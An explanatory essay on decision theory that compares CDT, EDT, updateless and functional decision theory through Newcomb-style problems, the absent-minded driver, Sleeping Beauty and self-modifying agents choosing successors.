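Ahmed also asks how someone indifferent between pressing and refraining can be 90% confident that he will refrain. Schwarz compares him to a donkey between two equally good stacks of hay, which can settle on one stack and expect to eat from it without preferring it. Alternatively, the agent controls only how inclined he is towards each act, and some process below the level of his reasons determines which act he performs. In an earlier discussion of Death in Damascus, Schwarz was less sure what the man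 should do.

*Dicing with death* also discusses Ahmed's objection about a coin that Death can't predict. For a fee of 1, on a scale where survival is worth 100, the man can let the coin choose his city. This would cut his chance of dying from 90% to 50%. But when he is undecided, each city already looks worth 50, so the coin looks worth only 49. *Dicing with death* replies that the objection neglects the dynamics of deliberation. If deliberation leaves the man undecided and Death can't foresee how his indecision will end, he has an even chance of surviving without paying. If Death can foresee it, the man would be safer with the coin, but CDT still won't recommend it, because the values it assigns to the two cities always add up to 100, so at least one city is worth 50 or more, compared with 49 for the coin.

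Yudkowsky raised a similar objection with Joyce. An agent in the 50–50 equilibrium would pay $1 for a ticket that pays $11 if it survives, because it values the ticket at $5.50. But if Death predicts the agent's destination correctly 99% of the time, the ticket is worth only 11 cents. Both objections depend on whether the agent's final choice is as unpredictable to Death as it is to the agent.

### Can an agent predict what it is deciding?

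All of this assumes that the agent can have a credence about its own choice while making it. Isaac Levi and Wolfgang Spohn denied that it can, and Levi's slogan was that deliberation crowds out prediction.

Their main argument assumes that an agent's credences show in the bets it is willing to make. Suppose somebody offers the man a ticket that pays $1 if he goes to Aleppo. If he is otherwise indifferent between the cities, he should be willing to pay 99 cents, since he can buy the ticket and then go. Because he can make the ticket pay out, the price doesn't measure how likely he thought he was to go. Spohn added that a decision doesn't depend on the probabilities of the agent's own acts, because the agent evaluates each act by supposing that it performs it.

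One answer is that bets measure credences imperfectly. A bet can change how likely an event is, but that doesn't show that the person betting had no credence in it. People also seem to predict their own choices while they are still deciding, as when someone books a table for dinner because she thinks she will probably go.

A second answer is that the agent's other beliefs can determine his credence about his own choice. Suppose the man has a 42% credence that the book names Aleppo and thinks the book is 90% reliable. If q is his credence that he will choose Aleppo, then 0.1 + 0.8q = 0.42, so q must be 0.4. Levi could deny that the man has any credence about his choice only by also denying that he has one about the book, and CDT needs the credence about the book to evaluate either city. EDT and ratifiability could use only credences conditional on each act, but Skyrms's dynamics could not.

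*Embedded Agency* (2019) observes that standard Bayesian models give probability 1 to every logical truth, so an agent that knows its own source code should already know its action. Realistic agents can't work out everything that follows from their code, but they still risk learning their action too early, so that prediction replaces deliberation.

### The adversarial offer

The agents in these stories can change their minds without penalty. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes a seller who can profit from a buyer's changes of mind. She offers two boxes at $1 each, and the buyer may take one or neither. Yesterday she put $3 in each box that she predicted he would not buy. Her prediction is right 75% of the time.

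A box that somebody buys therefore contains $3 only a quarter of the time, and the average buyer loses

$1 − 0.25 × $3 = $0.25

EDT recommends buying nothing. A CDT buyer holds the prediction fixed. Let p₁ and p₂ be his credences that the seller predicted he would buy the first box and the second box. He thinks the first box is full with probability 1 − p₁ and the second with probability 1 − p₂. Since p₁ + p₂ can't exceed 1, these two probabilities add up to at least 1, and one of them must be at least 0.5. He expects that box to earn him at least

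0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50

so he buys it. Once he has paid, he agrees with the seller that it is probably empty.

Oesterheld and Conitzer then turn this expected loss into a certain one. On Monday the seller offers to cancel Tuesday's sale for $0.20. The buyer knows that he would otherwise buy a box on Tuesday, and on Monday he expects that purchase to lose him $0.25 on average. He pays the $0.20, although he could have refused both offers and lost nothing. This is a Dutch book, a set of deals that an agent accepts one by one and that together guarantee a loss.

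The seller needs to predict the buyer's choice only slightly better than chance. If she predicts his box correctly 55% of the time, she can put $2.10 in the other one. The buyer still expects to gain at least $0.05 from one of the boxes, and she makes about $0.055 per sale. People are fairly easy to predict even when they try not to be. Oesterheld and Conitzer cite a rock-paper-scissors program that had won 61% more rounds than it lost out of about 2.2 million. A seller who has the code of a deterministic program can predict it perfectly. Neal leaves open whether anyone could set up the offer.

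In *More troublesome sequential choices*, Schwarz holds that a choice must maximise expected utility by the buyer's credences when he makes it, and rejects the assumption that CDT uses his credences from before he deliberates. Buying a box fails this test, because deciding on one makes the other look better. Refusing both fails too, because a buyer who expects to refuse thinks each box is at least 75% likely to be full. On Schwarz's version, the buyer should therefore stay undecided between the boxes. If the seller can't predict which one he will end up buying, the buyer makes $0.50 on average and does better than an EDT agent.

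If the seller can foresee it, the buyer has no stable choice or stable state of indecision. Schwarz still finds buying nothing intuitively better, but says he could understand someone who thought there is no rational recommendation here. Oesterheld and Conitzer add that a seller who sees the buyer toss a coin could empty both boxes. Randomising then costs him about $1, so he goes back to choosing a box, and she goes back to predicting which. This version seems to me the hardest for CDT to answer and the closest to the situation of a program whose code other people can read.

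Another solution is to drop the requirement that the buyer have a single credence for each box. Suppose he thinks the chance that a given box is full is anywhere from 25% to 75%, and judges each option by its worst case. Buying either box then has a worst-case expected value of −$0.25, so he buys neither. In Newcomb's problem he still takes both boxes, since that option dominates. Oesterheld and Conitzer consider this one of the more promising solutions.

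Even a ratifiable choice can lose money. Schwarz discusses a case by the philosopher Dmitri Gallow in which an agent has taken one of three boxes, A, B or C, and may pay $60 to swap it for the next one. A reliable predictor has put nothing in the box she expects the agent to end up with, $100 in the one after it, and a debt of $100 in the third. If the agent holds A and expects to keep it, then B contains $100, so swapping gains $40. If it expects to swap, A contains the debt and B contains nothing, so swapping loses $60 but keeping A would lose $100. Swapping is $40 better either way, yet agents who swap lose $60, while those who keep their box break even. Schwarz replies that the setup favours EDT agents, as Newcomb's problem does, because the predictor puts the debt in an agent's first box only if the agent will swap.

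### What learning agents settle on

A value-based reinforcement learner estimates how much reward each action earns, usually takes the action with the highest estimate, and sometimes tries another. In 2021, Bell, Linsefors, Oesterheld and Skalse studied such learners in environments where rewards can depend on the learner's policy as well as its actions. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) report in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* that Bell and colleagues found these learners can converge only to ratifiable policies and may not converge to the best policy.

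It is easy to see why with the small version of Newcomb's problem that Aryal and colleagues use. The transparent box holds $1, and the opaque box holds $10 if the predictor expects one-boxing. The predictor reads the probability q with which the policy takes one box, and fills the opaque box with probability

(2α − 1)q + (1 − α)

where α is its accuracy. Suppose α is 0.9 and the learner takes one box 95% of the time. The opaque box is then full 86% of the time. One-boxing earns $8.60 on average, and the occasional experiment with two-boxing earns $9.60. The learner shifts towards two-boxing, which makes the predictor fill the box less often, but two-boxing still earns $1 more at every stage. It ends up earning $2 a round, when it could have earned $9 by always taking one box. In Death in Damascus the learner may never settle, because each city becomes worse as it goes there more often.

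*Extending Environments To Measure Self-Reflection In Reinforcement Learning* (2021) generalises these environments. Its environments can run a copy of the agent on an invented history, for instance to compute what the agent would have done if all its past rewards had been zero. One-boxing is the optimal strategy in this form of Newcomb's problem.

The agent in the 2026 paper evaluates whole policies instead of single actions. It calculates that taking one box with probability q earns

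10 × [(2α − 1)q + (1 − α)] + (1 − q)

on average. This increases with q whenever α is above 0.55, so the agent should always take one box above that accuracy and always take both below it. In simulations averaged over 1,000 episodes, it did.

The result is weak evidence about learning, because Aryal and colleagues gave the agent the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy in advance. It is also weak evidence about infra-Bayesianism, the theory the agent is built on, which handles some uncertainty by planning for the worst case instead of assigning probabilities. Because the environment was fully known, the agent had no worst case to plan for. It did well because it treated the contents of the box as depending on its policy. Aryal and colleagues say that the same approach succeeds in Death in Damascus, where the best policy is to choose each city half the time, but they give no data to support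 this.

A separate experiment tested the worst-case rule on a choice between two arms of a gambling machine. In risky worlds, the arm that paid out more often also carried a small chance of losing 1,000. When 99% of worlds were risky but an ordinary Bayesian agent initially believed that only 1% were, it suffered the large loss in 65% of runs, compared with 4% for the worst-case agent. When 99% of worlds were safe and the Bayesian agent knew this, its median shortfall from the best possible policy was 0.4, compared with 39.6 for the worst-case agent. A buyer who assumes the worst to protect himself from the adversarial offer should therefore expect to turn down boxes worth buying in other situations.

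## Choosing an act, a policy or a successor

Aryal and colleagues' agent took one box because it compared whole policies instead of single actions. A policy assigns an action to each observation the agent might make. So an agent can see itself as choosing between one box and two, or as choosing a rule for all such decisions. If it is a program that can rewrite itself, it can also choose the procedure that will make its future decisions.

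Choosing an act, a policy or a successor can give different answers, so these are not three descriptions of one choice. The simplest example involves no predictor.

### The absent-minded driver

Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, describe a man in a bar planning his midnight drive home. His home is at the second exit from the highway, and reaching it is worth 4. The first exit leads to a disastrous area, worth 0. If he passes both exits, he spends the night in a motel, worth 1. The two exits look the same to him, and he won't remember whether he has already passed one.

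He therefore can't plan to continue at the first junction and exit at the second. Always exiting is worth 0, and always continuing is worth 1. He does better by tossing a coin at each junction, which is worth 1.25. If he continues with probability p at each junction, the trip is worth

V(p) = 4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p²

This is highest when p is 2/3, and the plan is then worth 4/3.

Now suppose he reaches a junction and thinks again. If he made this trip many times, he would visit the second junction twice for every three visits to the first, so his credence that he is at the first should be 0.6. From there, continuing with probability p is worth 4p − 3p². From the second junction it is worth 4(1 − p) + p = 4 − 3p. His expected value is

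0.6(4p − 3p²) + 0.4(4 − 3p) = 1.6 + 1.2p − 1.8p²

The plan scores 1.6 by this calculation, but continuing with probability 1/3 scores 1.8. He now wants to exit twice as often as he planned, although he knew in the bar that he would reach a junction and his preferences haven't changed. If he follows the new rule at both junctions, the expected payoff of the trip is only 1.

He would soon want to revise the new rule too. A driver who continues only a third of the time should be 75% confident that he is at the first junction, and with that credence the best p is 1/2. If he keeps revising in this way, p converges to 4/9. Piccione and Rubinstein show that this is the only rule he would never want to revise, but its expected payoff, calculated in the bar, is only 1.19.

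### Changing one junction at a time

Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, deny that there is any paradox. They argue that a driver at one junction can decide only what he does there, and has to take his behaviour at the other junction as given. Suppose he expects to follow the plan at the other junction. His two options are then worth

U(exit) = 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 4 = 1.6

U(continue) = 0.6 × (1/3 × 4 + 2/3 × 1) + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6

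He has no reason to depart from the plan. The earlier calculation was wrong because it counted a change at the second junction twice, once as something he might do later and once as something he might be doing now.

This is the same idea as ratifiability, and it has similar drawbacks. If the driver can't randomise, neither option passes the test. If he plans always to continue, he thinks he is equally likely to be at either junction, so exiting looks worth 2 and continuing only 1. If he plans always to exit, he must be at the first junction, because he would never get past it, and so he should continue.

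A bad plan can also pass. Suppose we change the payoffs to 1 for the first exit, 0 for the second and 2 for the motel. A driver who always continues gets 2. But a driver who expects to exit at every junction is sure he is at the first one, and thinks that if he continued, he would take the second exit and get 0. He therefore exits and gets 1.

Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) also ask, in their reply to critics, *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*, why the driver should think that changing his mind at one junction is no evidence about what he does at the other, when the two look identical. The same dispute arises over Newcomb's problem. Aumann and his co-authors hold the driver's choice at the other junction fixed, as CDT does, while an agent who follows EDT would expect his choices to match. According to the LessWrong page *absent minded driver dilemma*, the driver creates the whole problem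 himself, since there is no outside predictor.

Itzhak Gilboa proposed treating the driver as two separate agents, each equally likely to reach a junction first. This redescription adds a plan in which one agent always exits and the other always continues, which would be worth 2 on average. The driver can't carry out that plan because he can't tell which of the two agents he is.

### Matching beliefs to a decision theory

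The driver's credence of 0.6 is controversial. In the Sleeping Beauty problem, researchers put Beauty to sleep and toss a fair coin. They wake her once if it lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and a drug makes her forget each waking. When she wakes, how confident should she be that the coin landed heads? "Thirders" answer 1/3, because if the experiment were repeated many times, about a third of her wakings would follow heads. "Halfers" answer 1/2, because she always knew that she would wake up and has learned nothing about the coin.

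*The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (2023) sets out general versions of both rules. Under generalized thirding, the credence in a location is the probability of reaching it divided by the expected number of indistinguishable visits. For the driver's first junction, that is 1 / (1 + 2/3) = 0.6. Halving divides each trip's prior probability equally among the junctions on that trip. A third of trips end at the first exit and the rest pass through both junctions, so a halfer's credence in the first junction is 1/3 + (1/2 × 2/3) = 2/3.

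Thirding changes the driver's expectations without any news. He values the plan at 4/3 in the bar and at 1.6 when he reaches a junction. In *The Forgetful Passenger* (1997), Aumann, Hart and Perry accept that absent-mindedness can change probabilities in this way. They imagine a passenger in a car that exits with probability 1/2 at each junction. Before the trip, the passenger gives the car a 1/2 chance of taking the first exit. At a junction, a passenger who is a thirder is 2/3 confident that it is the first, and so gives the car only a 1/3 chance of taking the first exit.

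Which belief rule the driver needs depends on his decision theory. Under EDT, choosing p is evidence that he continues with probability p at both junctions. With halving, his credence in each possible ending is then the same as it was in the bar, so p is again worth 4p − 3p² and he keeps to the plan. With thirding, the value becomes

(8p − 6p²) / (1 + p)

which is highest when p is about 0.53. Trips that pass both junctions now count twice, although they pay only once. CDT has the opposite requirement. It fits the plan with thirding, as Aumann and colleagues' calculation shows. With halving, exiting is worth 1.33 under the plan and continuing is worth 1.67, so the driver continues more often, until the two options tie at a p of about 0.74.

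| Probability of continuing | Halving | Thirding |
|---|---|---|
| EDT | 2/3, as planned | 0.53 |
| CDT | 0.74 | 2/3, as planned |

Schwarz (2008), in *The Absentminded Driver*, concludes that halfers face no paradox. Piccione and Rubinstein thought that halving made no difference, which is right if the driver's credence that he is at the first junction stays fixed as he considers different values of p. But a halfer who follows EDT lets that credence vary with p. In the later *Lost memories and useless coins*, Schwarz finds that the four combinations of EDT or CDT with halving or thirding all give different solutions. Even the two that fit the plan differ, because EDT with halving ranks the plan above every other value of p, while CDT with thirding only ranks it at least as high.

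R. A. Briggs reached the same pairings in 2010 by asking which agents a bookmaker could exploit. Beauty will make the same bet at every waking, so she bets twice if the coin lands tails. An evidential decision theorist already counts both bets, so she would weight tails too heavily if she were also a thirder. A causal decision theorist counts only the bet in front of her, so she needs the thirder's extra credence in tails to make up for leaving out the other bet. Oesterheld and Conitzer extended the comparison in 2022. In problems where the agent's choices are linked only because exact copies make them, the best advance plan always passes the test under CDT with thirding and under EDT with halving. Worse plans may pass too, as in the example with the changed payoffs.

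### Predictions as copies of the agent

Newcomb's problem can become a case like this if the predictor simulates the agent. Neal appealed to such a simulation to recommend one-boxing against a nearly perfect predictor. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, ask how widely this approach applies.

Take a predictor that is right only 75% of the time. It might toss a coin, fill the opaque box at random on heads, and on tails simulate the agent and copy its choice. The agent chooses once if the coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, just as Beauty wakes once or twice. A thirder's credence that she is in the simulation is therefore 1/3. If she is, one-boxing causes the predictor to fill the box, and otherwise it costs her $1,000. By CDT's own calculation, one-boxing is better by

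1/3 × $1,000,000 − 2/3 × $1,000 = $332,667

Cooper and colleagues suggest that an agent might reason like this even when the predictor runs no simulation, because anything guaranteed to act as she does should count as a copy of her. This leads to some strange beliefs. In one of their examples, a prisoner's twin must make the same decision twice. The prisoner can represent the twin as running three simulations of her each time and usually doing what most of them do. She then has a credence of only 1/7 that she is the real prisoner.

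The best advance policy is provably compatible with causal decision theory whenever the link between the agent's policy and the rest of the world is smooth enough. If a tiny change in the agent's policy can make a large difference to the predictor's policy, there are cases in which no reasonable rule works for setting the agent's beliefs about whether it is being simulated. If the agent is certain that nobody is simulating it, the argument depends entirely on whether it should identify with a prediction of itself, and a two-boxer has no obvious reason to do so.

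### When the agent has learned something

The driver learns nothing between the bar and the junction, so he has no good reason to change his mind. In the next three problems, the agent learns something that seems to remove the reason for carrying out the plan.

The first is Parfit's hitchhiker, named after the philosopher Derek Parfit. An agent is dying in the desert. A driver will take it to the city only if she expects it to pay her $1,000 when they arrive. In the version that Yudkowsky and Soares use, she can detect lies with 99% accuracy, and being left behind is as bad as losing $1,000,000. Once the agent reaches the city, the driver has no way to make it pay.

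Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes is similar. The agent can see whether the larger box is full before it chooses. The predictor put $1,000,000 in that box only if it expected the agent to leave the $1,000 behind after seeing the million.

In counterfactual mugging, which Vladimir Nesov described on LessWrong in 2009, a reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, the predictor asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, the predictor gives the agent $10,000, but only if the agent would have paid on tails. The agent hears about the game after the coin has landed tails, and the game will never be repeated.

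If the predictor is right 99% of the time in the transparent-box problem and always right in the mugging, the policies have these values in advance:

| | Give up the money | Keep the money | Cost when the time comes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parfit's hitchhiker | −$10,990 | −$990,000 | $1,000 |
| Transparent boxes | $990,010 | $11,000 | $1,000 |
| Counterfactual mugging | $4,950 | $0 | $100 |

An agent that gives up the money in all three problems does much better on average. But at the moment of choice, CDT and EDT both recommend keeping it. The hitchhiker is already in the city, so paying would give no further evidence that the driver stopped. The agent that can see the million already knows what is in the box.

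This has an odd consequence for EDT. Suppose an agent that follows EDT faces the ordinary opaque box and somebody offers to lift the lid. If the agent looks, it will take both boxes whatever it sees, and the predictor will probably have foreseen that. Looking is therefore worth $11,000 and not looking is worth $990,000, so the agent should be willing to pay up to $979,000 to keep the lid on.

The mugging is a harder case than the hitchhiker. A hitchhiker who pays is at least alive and in the city, but the agent in the mugging has received nothing and never will, because it would have received the $10,000 only if the coin had landed the other way.

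Description invariance doesn't determine whether the agent should pay. If we write out the options in full, "hand over $100 now" costs $100, while "pay whenever the coin lands tails" costs $100 on tails and brings in $10,000 on heads. The results differ, so these are different options, and an agent may value them differently. To show that the agent should pay, we need a reason to think it is choosing the policy and not just the act.

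### Updateless decision theory

Updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed on LessWrong in 2009, makes the policy the thing to be chosen. Where Cr₀ is the agent's credence before it observes anything, a policy π has the value

W(π) = Σ Cr₀(w | π) × u(w)

where w runs over complete ways the world might be. The agent finds the policy with the highest value and then does whatever that policy prescribes for what it has observed. The observation tells it which line of the policy to carry out, but doesn't change the weights. (How to suppose that a program has a policy it may not in fact have is a separate difficulty.)

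In the mugging, heads and tails therefore keep their weights of 1/2 after the coin has landed. Paying is worth $4,950 and refusing is worth nothing, so the agent pays. It also pays the driver who rescued it, and leaves the $1,000 behind when it sees a full box. In each case the agent acts as it planned to, because it never makes the second calculation that disagreed with the first.

Dai applies the theory to the driver in a LessWrong post also called *The Absent-Minded Driver*. He writes the highway as a short program that calls the driver's decision procedure twice, with a fresh random input each time. The procedure calculates the average payoff of every way it could respond to those inputs, and the best is to exit on a third of them. It does not estimate which junction it is at. A comment below the post concedes that this makes UDT unsatisfying as an account of belief, since the driver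 surely has some credence about where he is.

The main objection is that UDT requires the agent to pay for outcomes that it knows did not happen. People are happy to have paid for fire insurance even if their house never burned down, but they pay while there might still be a fire. The agent in the mugging is like someone who gets the bill after a year without a fire and never signed a contract. A defender of UDT can reply that in this story only people who would pay such a bill ever get the cover. That is true, and it explains why an agent would want to be someone who pays, but not what the agent gains by paying once it knows how the coin landed. The objection is stronger in cases like Bomb, where following the policy kills the agent.

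Some philosophers accept the reasoning behind UDT without accepting the theory. Cooper and colleagues cite David Gauthier and Christopher Meacham for the idea of judging an act by whether the agent would have wanted to commit herself to it at some earlier time, which may be hypothetical. An agent could also pay because she suspects that she is in a simulation. If the predictor simulates the request for money whenever the coin lands heads, a thirder who hears the request should assign a probability of 1/2 to being in the simulation. Under CDT, paying is then worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, provided that she cares about the money the real agent would receive. She pays, as UDT recommends, but only because she isn't sure that the coin landed tails.

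UDT also relies heavily on the prior. A different predictor might give $10,000 to agents who would refuse to pay a mugger. If the agent initially thought such predictors were more common, its best policy may be to refuse, even when it faces the ordinary kind. An agent that updates can correct a mistaken prior, but an updateless agent uses new evidence only in the ways its original credences recommend, so a bad prior can keep costing it money long after the evidence counts against that prior.

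### What a CDT agent would build

An agent that can't bring itself to pay when the time comes may still be able to arrange for something else to decide. Dai suggests that Aumann and his co-authors may have overlooked the simple solution partly because they weren't thinking about an AI, which can modify itself to use any decision theory.

Suppose a program that follows CDT can rewrite itself at noon and expects to face Newcomb's problem twice that evening. One predictor scanned its code at 11 a.m., and the other will scan the new code at 1 p.m. Each is right 99% of the time.

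The program's choice at noon causally affects the afternoon scan. If it installs a procedure that takes one box from the afternoon predictor, it can expect $990,000, compared with $11,000 for a procedure that takes two. But it can't change what the morning predictor already put in the box, so a procedure that takes both of that predictor's boxes earns $1,000 more whatever they contain. The best successor by CDT's standards therefore takes one box if the scan came after noon and two if it came before.

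The successor would also cooperate in a twin prisoner's dilemma with a copy made that afternoon, because the design chosen at noon causes both to cooperate. It would defect against a copy made that morning, even if that copy had rewritten itself in exactly the same way at the same time.

Cooper and colleagues make a similar point about what a CDT agent would commit to in advance. If the predictor bases its prediction on the agent's DNA at birth, CDT recommends two-boxing whenever the agent later considers the choice, even long before the game.

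This successor looks absurd to a critic. The evening games have the same payoffs and equally good predictors, but the successor probably leaves one with a million dollars and the other with a thousand because of when the scans were taken. A defender of CDT will say that the time of the scan matters because it determines what the program could affect when it chose its successor. That explains the program's choice at noon, but it is less clear why noon should still matter to the successor in the evening, when it can affect neither prediction.

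A program that follows EDT would also prefer to rewrite itself, but for it the timing that matters is when it learns what the boxes contain. Before it has seen any boxes, installing a procedure that leaves the $1,000 behind when it sees a million is good news about every predictor it may meet, including those that scanned it years ago. Once it has seen that a particular box is full, installing the procedure for that box would no longer be good news.

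Yudkowsky's *Timeless Decision Theory* treats the decision-maker as a computation whose result may be correlated with results elsewhere. On this view, one-boxing makes sense against the morning predictor too, because that predictor was also working out the program's choice.

### Whether a procedure should approve of itself

A decision procedure is reflectively stable if an agent that uses it to decide whether to replace it would keep it. CDT and EDT aren't stable in a world with predictors. UDT does better because the agent already follows the policy that looks best from its prior, so it would gain nothing from a successor that behaves the same way. This assumes that the agent can tell what its successor will do. It faces a further obstacle if it needs to trust the successor's proofs.

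No decision procedure is stable in every situation. If someone pays a million dollars to every program that stops using UDT, a program that follows UDT and wants money should stop using it, but this is not evidence for or against UDT. Parfit made the same point about people with the example of a robber who threatens a man's children to make him open a safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily irrational, so that threats no longer work on him. Parfit says that taking the drug was rational but that what the man does under its influence is irrational. A defender of CDT can likewise say that it is rational to create a successor that one-boxes, but that the successor's one-boxing is irrational.

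The comparison isn't perfect, because the eccentric rewards a program for using a different theory, whatever the program then does. Newcomb's predictor bases its reward only on how many boxes the agent will take, and it would reward a CDT agent that took one. So when a CDT agent builds a successor that one-boxes, it is trying to prevent choices that its own theory will recommend in a situation it has fully foreseen. Its options at noon differ from its options in the evening, but if it could, it would pay at noon to stop itself from following its theory's advice that evening, and this ought to count at least a little against the advice.

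Stability counts for much less in a theory's favour, because it is easy to achieve. A program that always keeps its current code is perfectly stable, however bad its other choices are.

In their reply, Piccione and Rubinstein include a test that favours a worse procedure over a better one. The driver runs a program that computes a rule for the junctions. Before carrying out the rule, he can replace the program with one that continues with a fixed probability from then on. If the original program computes the best plan and he is 60% confident that he is at the first junction, switching to any probability between 0 and 2/3 looks like an improvement. Switching to 1/3 appears to raise the expected value from 1.6 to 1.8. But a driver who would make this switch will make it at the first junction he reaches, and the trip will then have an expected value of 1. His 60% confidence was based on the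 assumption that he would not have switched there.

The only program that always passes this test is the one that exits with probability 5/9. Its expected payoff, calculated in the bar before the drive, is 1.19, compared with 4/3 for the best plan. Piccione and Rubinstein add that it is easy to invent another test that this program would fail.

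## Which computation the agent is running

An agent can change its view of what it is without changing its procedure. Under functional decision theory (FDT), it describes itself as a function, a rule that gives a fixed output for each input. The body in front of the boxes is then one thing that computes that function, and a predictor's model of the agent may be another.

Under CDT, the agent supposes that its act is different and changes only what the act causes. FDT moves the supposition back a step, from the act to the output of the function. As Yudkowsky and Soares and Levinstein and Soares describe it, the agent does the following:

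1. It identifies the function f that its decision process computes, and the current input x, which includes whatever it has observed.
2. For each option A, it supposes that f gives A on x.
3. It changes whatever depends on that output, wherever something computes f on x, and leaves everything else as it was.
4. It compares the expected results and picks the best.

In symbols,

F(A) = Σ Cr(S ‖ f(x) = A) × u(A & S)

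where the double bar means "on the supposition that". Observations enter only as part of x and don't change the credences, which is why FDT agrees with updateless decision theory about transparent boxes and Parfit's hitchhiker.

Yudkowsky and Soares call the relation in step 3 subjunctive dependence. Causal dependence is a special case of it. For example, a scribe in Paris who writes down whatever a calculator shows would have written something else if the result had been different. But if the calculator in Paris and another in Tokyo both happen to be pink, neither colour depends on the other, because buying a green one in Paris would have left the one in Tokyo pink.

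In Newcomb's problem, if we suppose that f outputs one-boxing, then the agent takes one box and the predictor is 99% likely to have predicted that. The same reasoning applies to two-boxing. Each option therefore has the same value as under EDT, and the agent takes one box.

In Levinstein and Soares's version of Death in Damascus, Death predicts perfectly, survival is worth $1,000 and fleeing costs $1. The agent dies either way, because Death's book names Aleppo if f gives "flee" and Damascus if f gives "stay". Staying saves the $1, so the agent stays, and thinking for longer doesn't change its choice.

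EDT recommends staying too. Levinstein and Soares separate the two theories with a case called XOR Blackmail. A woman hears a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and accurate predictor knows whether the rumour is true, and sends her a letter only if exactly one of two things holds: the house is sound and she will pay $1,000 on reading the letter, or it has termites and she won't pay. The letter arrives. Under EDT she pays, because paying would be excellent news about the house. Under FDT, her output affects whether the letter comes but not whether there are termites. If the chance of termites is t, paying whenever the letter comes costs her an average of

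t × $1,000,000 + (1 − t) × $1,000

and refusing costs t × $1,000,000. So she refuses, as she would under CDT.

The agent needs to know what depends on f before it can carry out step 3, and this isn't always obvious. For the button that kills all psychopaths, Levinstein and Soares suggest that being a psychopath depends on what one would do in various circumstances. Pressing would then make the agent a psychopath, so under FDT it never presses. They acknowledge other ways to model the case. If psychopathy were a fixed condition of the brain, like the smoking lesion, it wouldn't depend on f.

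The changes in step 3 can also extend far into the past. *On Functional Decision Theory* (Schwarz 2018) describes a man who knows that having children would make his life miserable. He also has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, he would probably not exist, and he values even a miserable existence highly. FDT therefore recommends that he have children, though he already exists and will be worse off for it.

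### MacAskill's two calculators

The philosopher William MacAskill argues that the agent can't even complete the first step. His argument, in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (MacAskill, 2019), has roughly these parts:

1. FDT's advice depends on which other physical processes compute the agent's function. It treats any remaining correlations as irrelevant unless the agent's act causes them.
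2. Which function a physical process computes depends on how we interpret its inputs and outputs.
3. Nothing in the physical facts makes one interpretation the correct one.
4. So there is no fact about whether the predictor is computing the agent's function, and FDT gives no definite advice.

MacAskill supports the second and third premises with the example of two calculators. One is ordinary, and the other comes from a foreign country and shows a minus sign exactly when ours would not. Given 6,288 + 1,048, the first shows 7,336 and the second shows −7,336. If the foreign minus sign means what ours does, the second calculator adds the numbers and reverses the sign. If people there write positive numbers with a minus sign, both calculators are doing addition and only the notation differs. He thinks there is no further fact about which of these the second calculator is really doing.

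He adds that the problem is worse on most accounts of physical computation, because they allow one process to run many algorithms at once. Part of the US economy might happen to share the structure of the agent's algorithm. To suppose that its algorithm gave a different output, the agent would then have to suppose a different economy as well as a different prediction, and weigh the consequences of both.

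In 2022 the philosophers Philippos Papayannopoulos, Nir Fresco and Oron Shagrir argued that discussions of this problem conflate two kinds of indeterminacy. One concerns what a system's states stand for. For example, an electronic gate whose output voltage is high only if both of its inputs are high computes "and" if high stands for 1, but "or" if low stands for 1.

The other kind concerns how we group physical states before giving them any meaning. Suppose a device has three voltage levels. Its output is high if both inputs are high, low if both are low, and medium otherwise. If we count low and medium together as 0, the device computes "and". If we count medium and high together as 1, it computes "or". In both cases 1 stands for the higher voltages, but the boundary between 0 and 1 is in a different place.

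The foreign calculator is an example of the first kind, since both sides agree on what its display shows, while the economy is an example of the second, since someone would have to choose which of its many events to group into a single computational state.

### Twins in differently coloured rooms

FDT can cope with many differences in notation. Suppose two copies of a program play the twin prisoner's dilemma, one in a red room and the other in a blue room. The second copy is also written in a slightly different language, which swaps the roles of capital and small letters. The programs have different texts and inputs, so it isn't obvious that they count as twins.

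Suppose we swap the words "red" and "blue" throughout the complete record of the steps by which the first program would arrive at "cooperate". If every step is still valid, the program would also cooperate in a blue room against a twin in a red one. The twin is in that position, so it cooperates too if translating a program into the other language never changes what it does. By the same reasoning, if the first program defects, so does its twin. The first program can therefore compare $1,000,000 each for cooperating with $1,000 each for defecting, without deciding whether the two programs are "really" the same.

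A relabelling works here only if the program's steps remain valid when the labels change. Swapping the colours would fail if the code had a line that made it defect in red rooms. It would also fail if the red room had a larger prize, unless the prizes were swapped too. We also have to fix the relabelling before we know the answer. Otherwise, someone could match any two programs by labelling whatever the second one does "cooperate". That label wouldn't change the first program's winnings, which depend on whether the twin leaves $1,000 on the table.

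The same approach works for the calculators. An agent that supposes the first will show 7,336 can infer that the second will show −7,336 without knowing what the minus sign means abroad. If a predictor's simulation writes "two" where the agent would say "one", the agent needs to know only whether the predictor then fills the box. Indeterminacy about meaning is therefore only a minor problem for FDT.

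Indeterminacy about grouping is more serious, because under a complicated enough grouping, almost any large system can be described as running almost any computation. One could count only groupings that save work, meaning those where knowing one system's output makes the other's easier to find. A grouping under which the economy computes an agent's decision would presumably fail this test, because constructing it would require working out the decision first.

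### Dependence as part of the agent's beliefs

Abram Demski, who works on updateless theories, agrees that FDT lacks an account of dependence and calls this a big challenge. But he thinks an agent can treat claims about dependence as part of its own view of the world, as Bayesians already do with a problem's probabilities, which needn't match any objective fact. He also argues that other theories need facts about computation. For example, anyone who thinks the mind is a computation needs such facts to say whether an organism is suffering.

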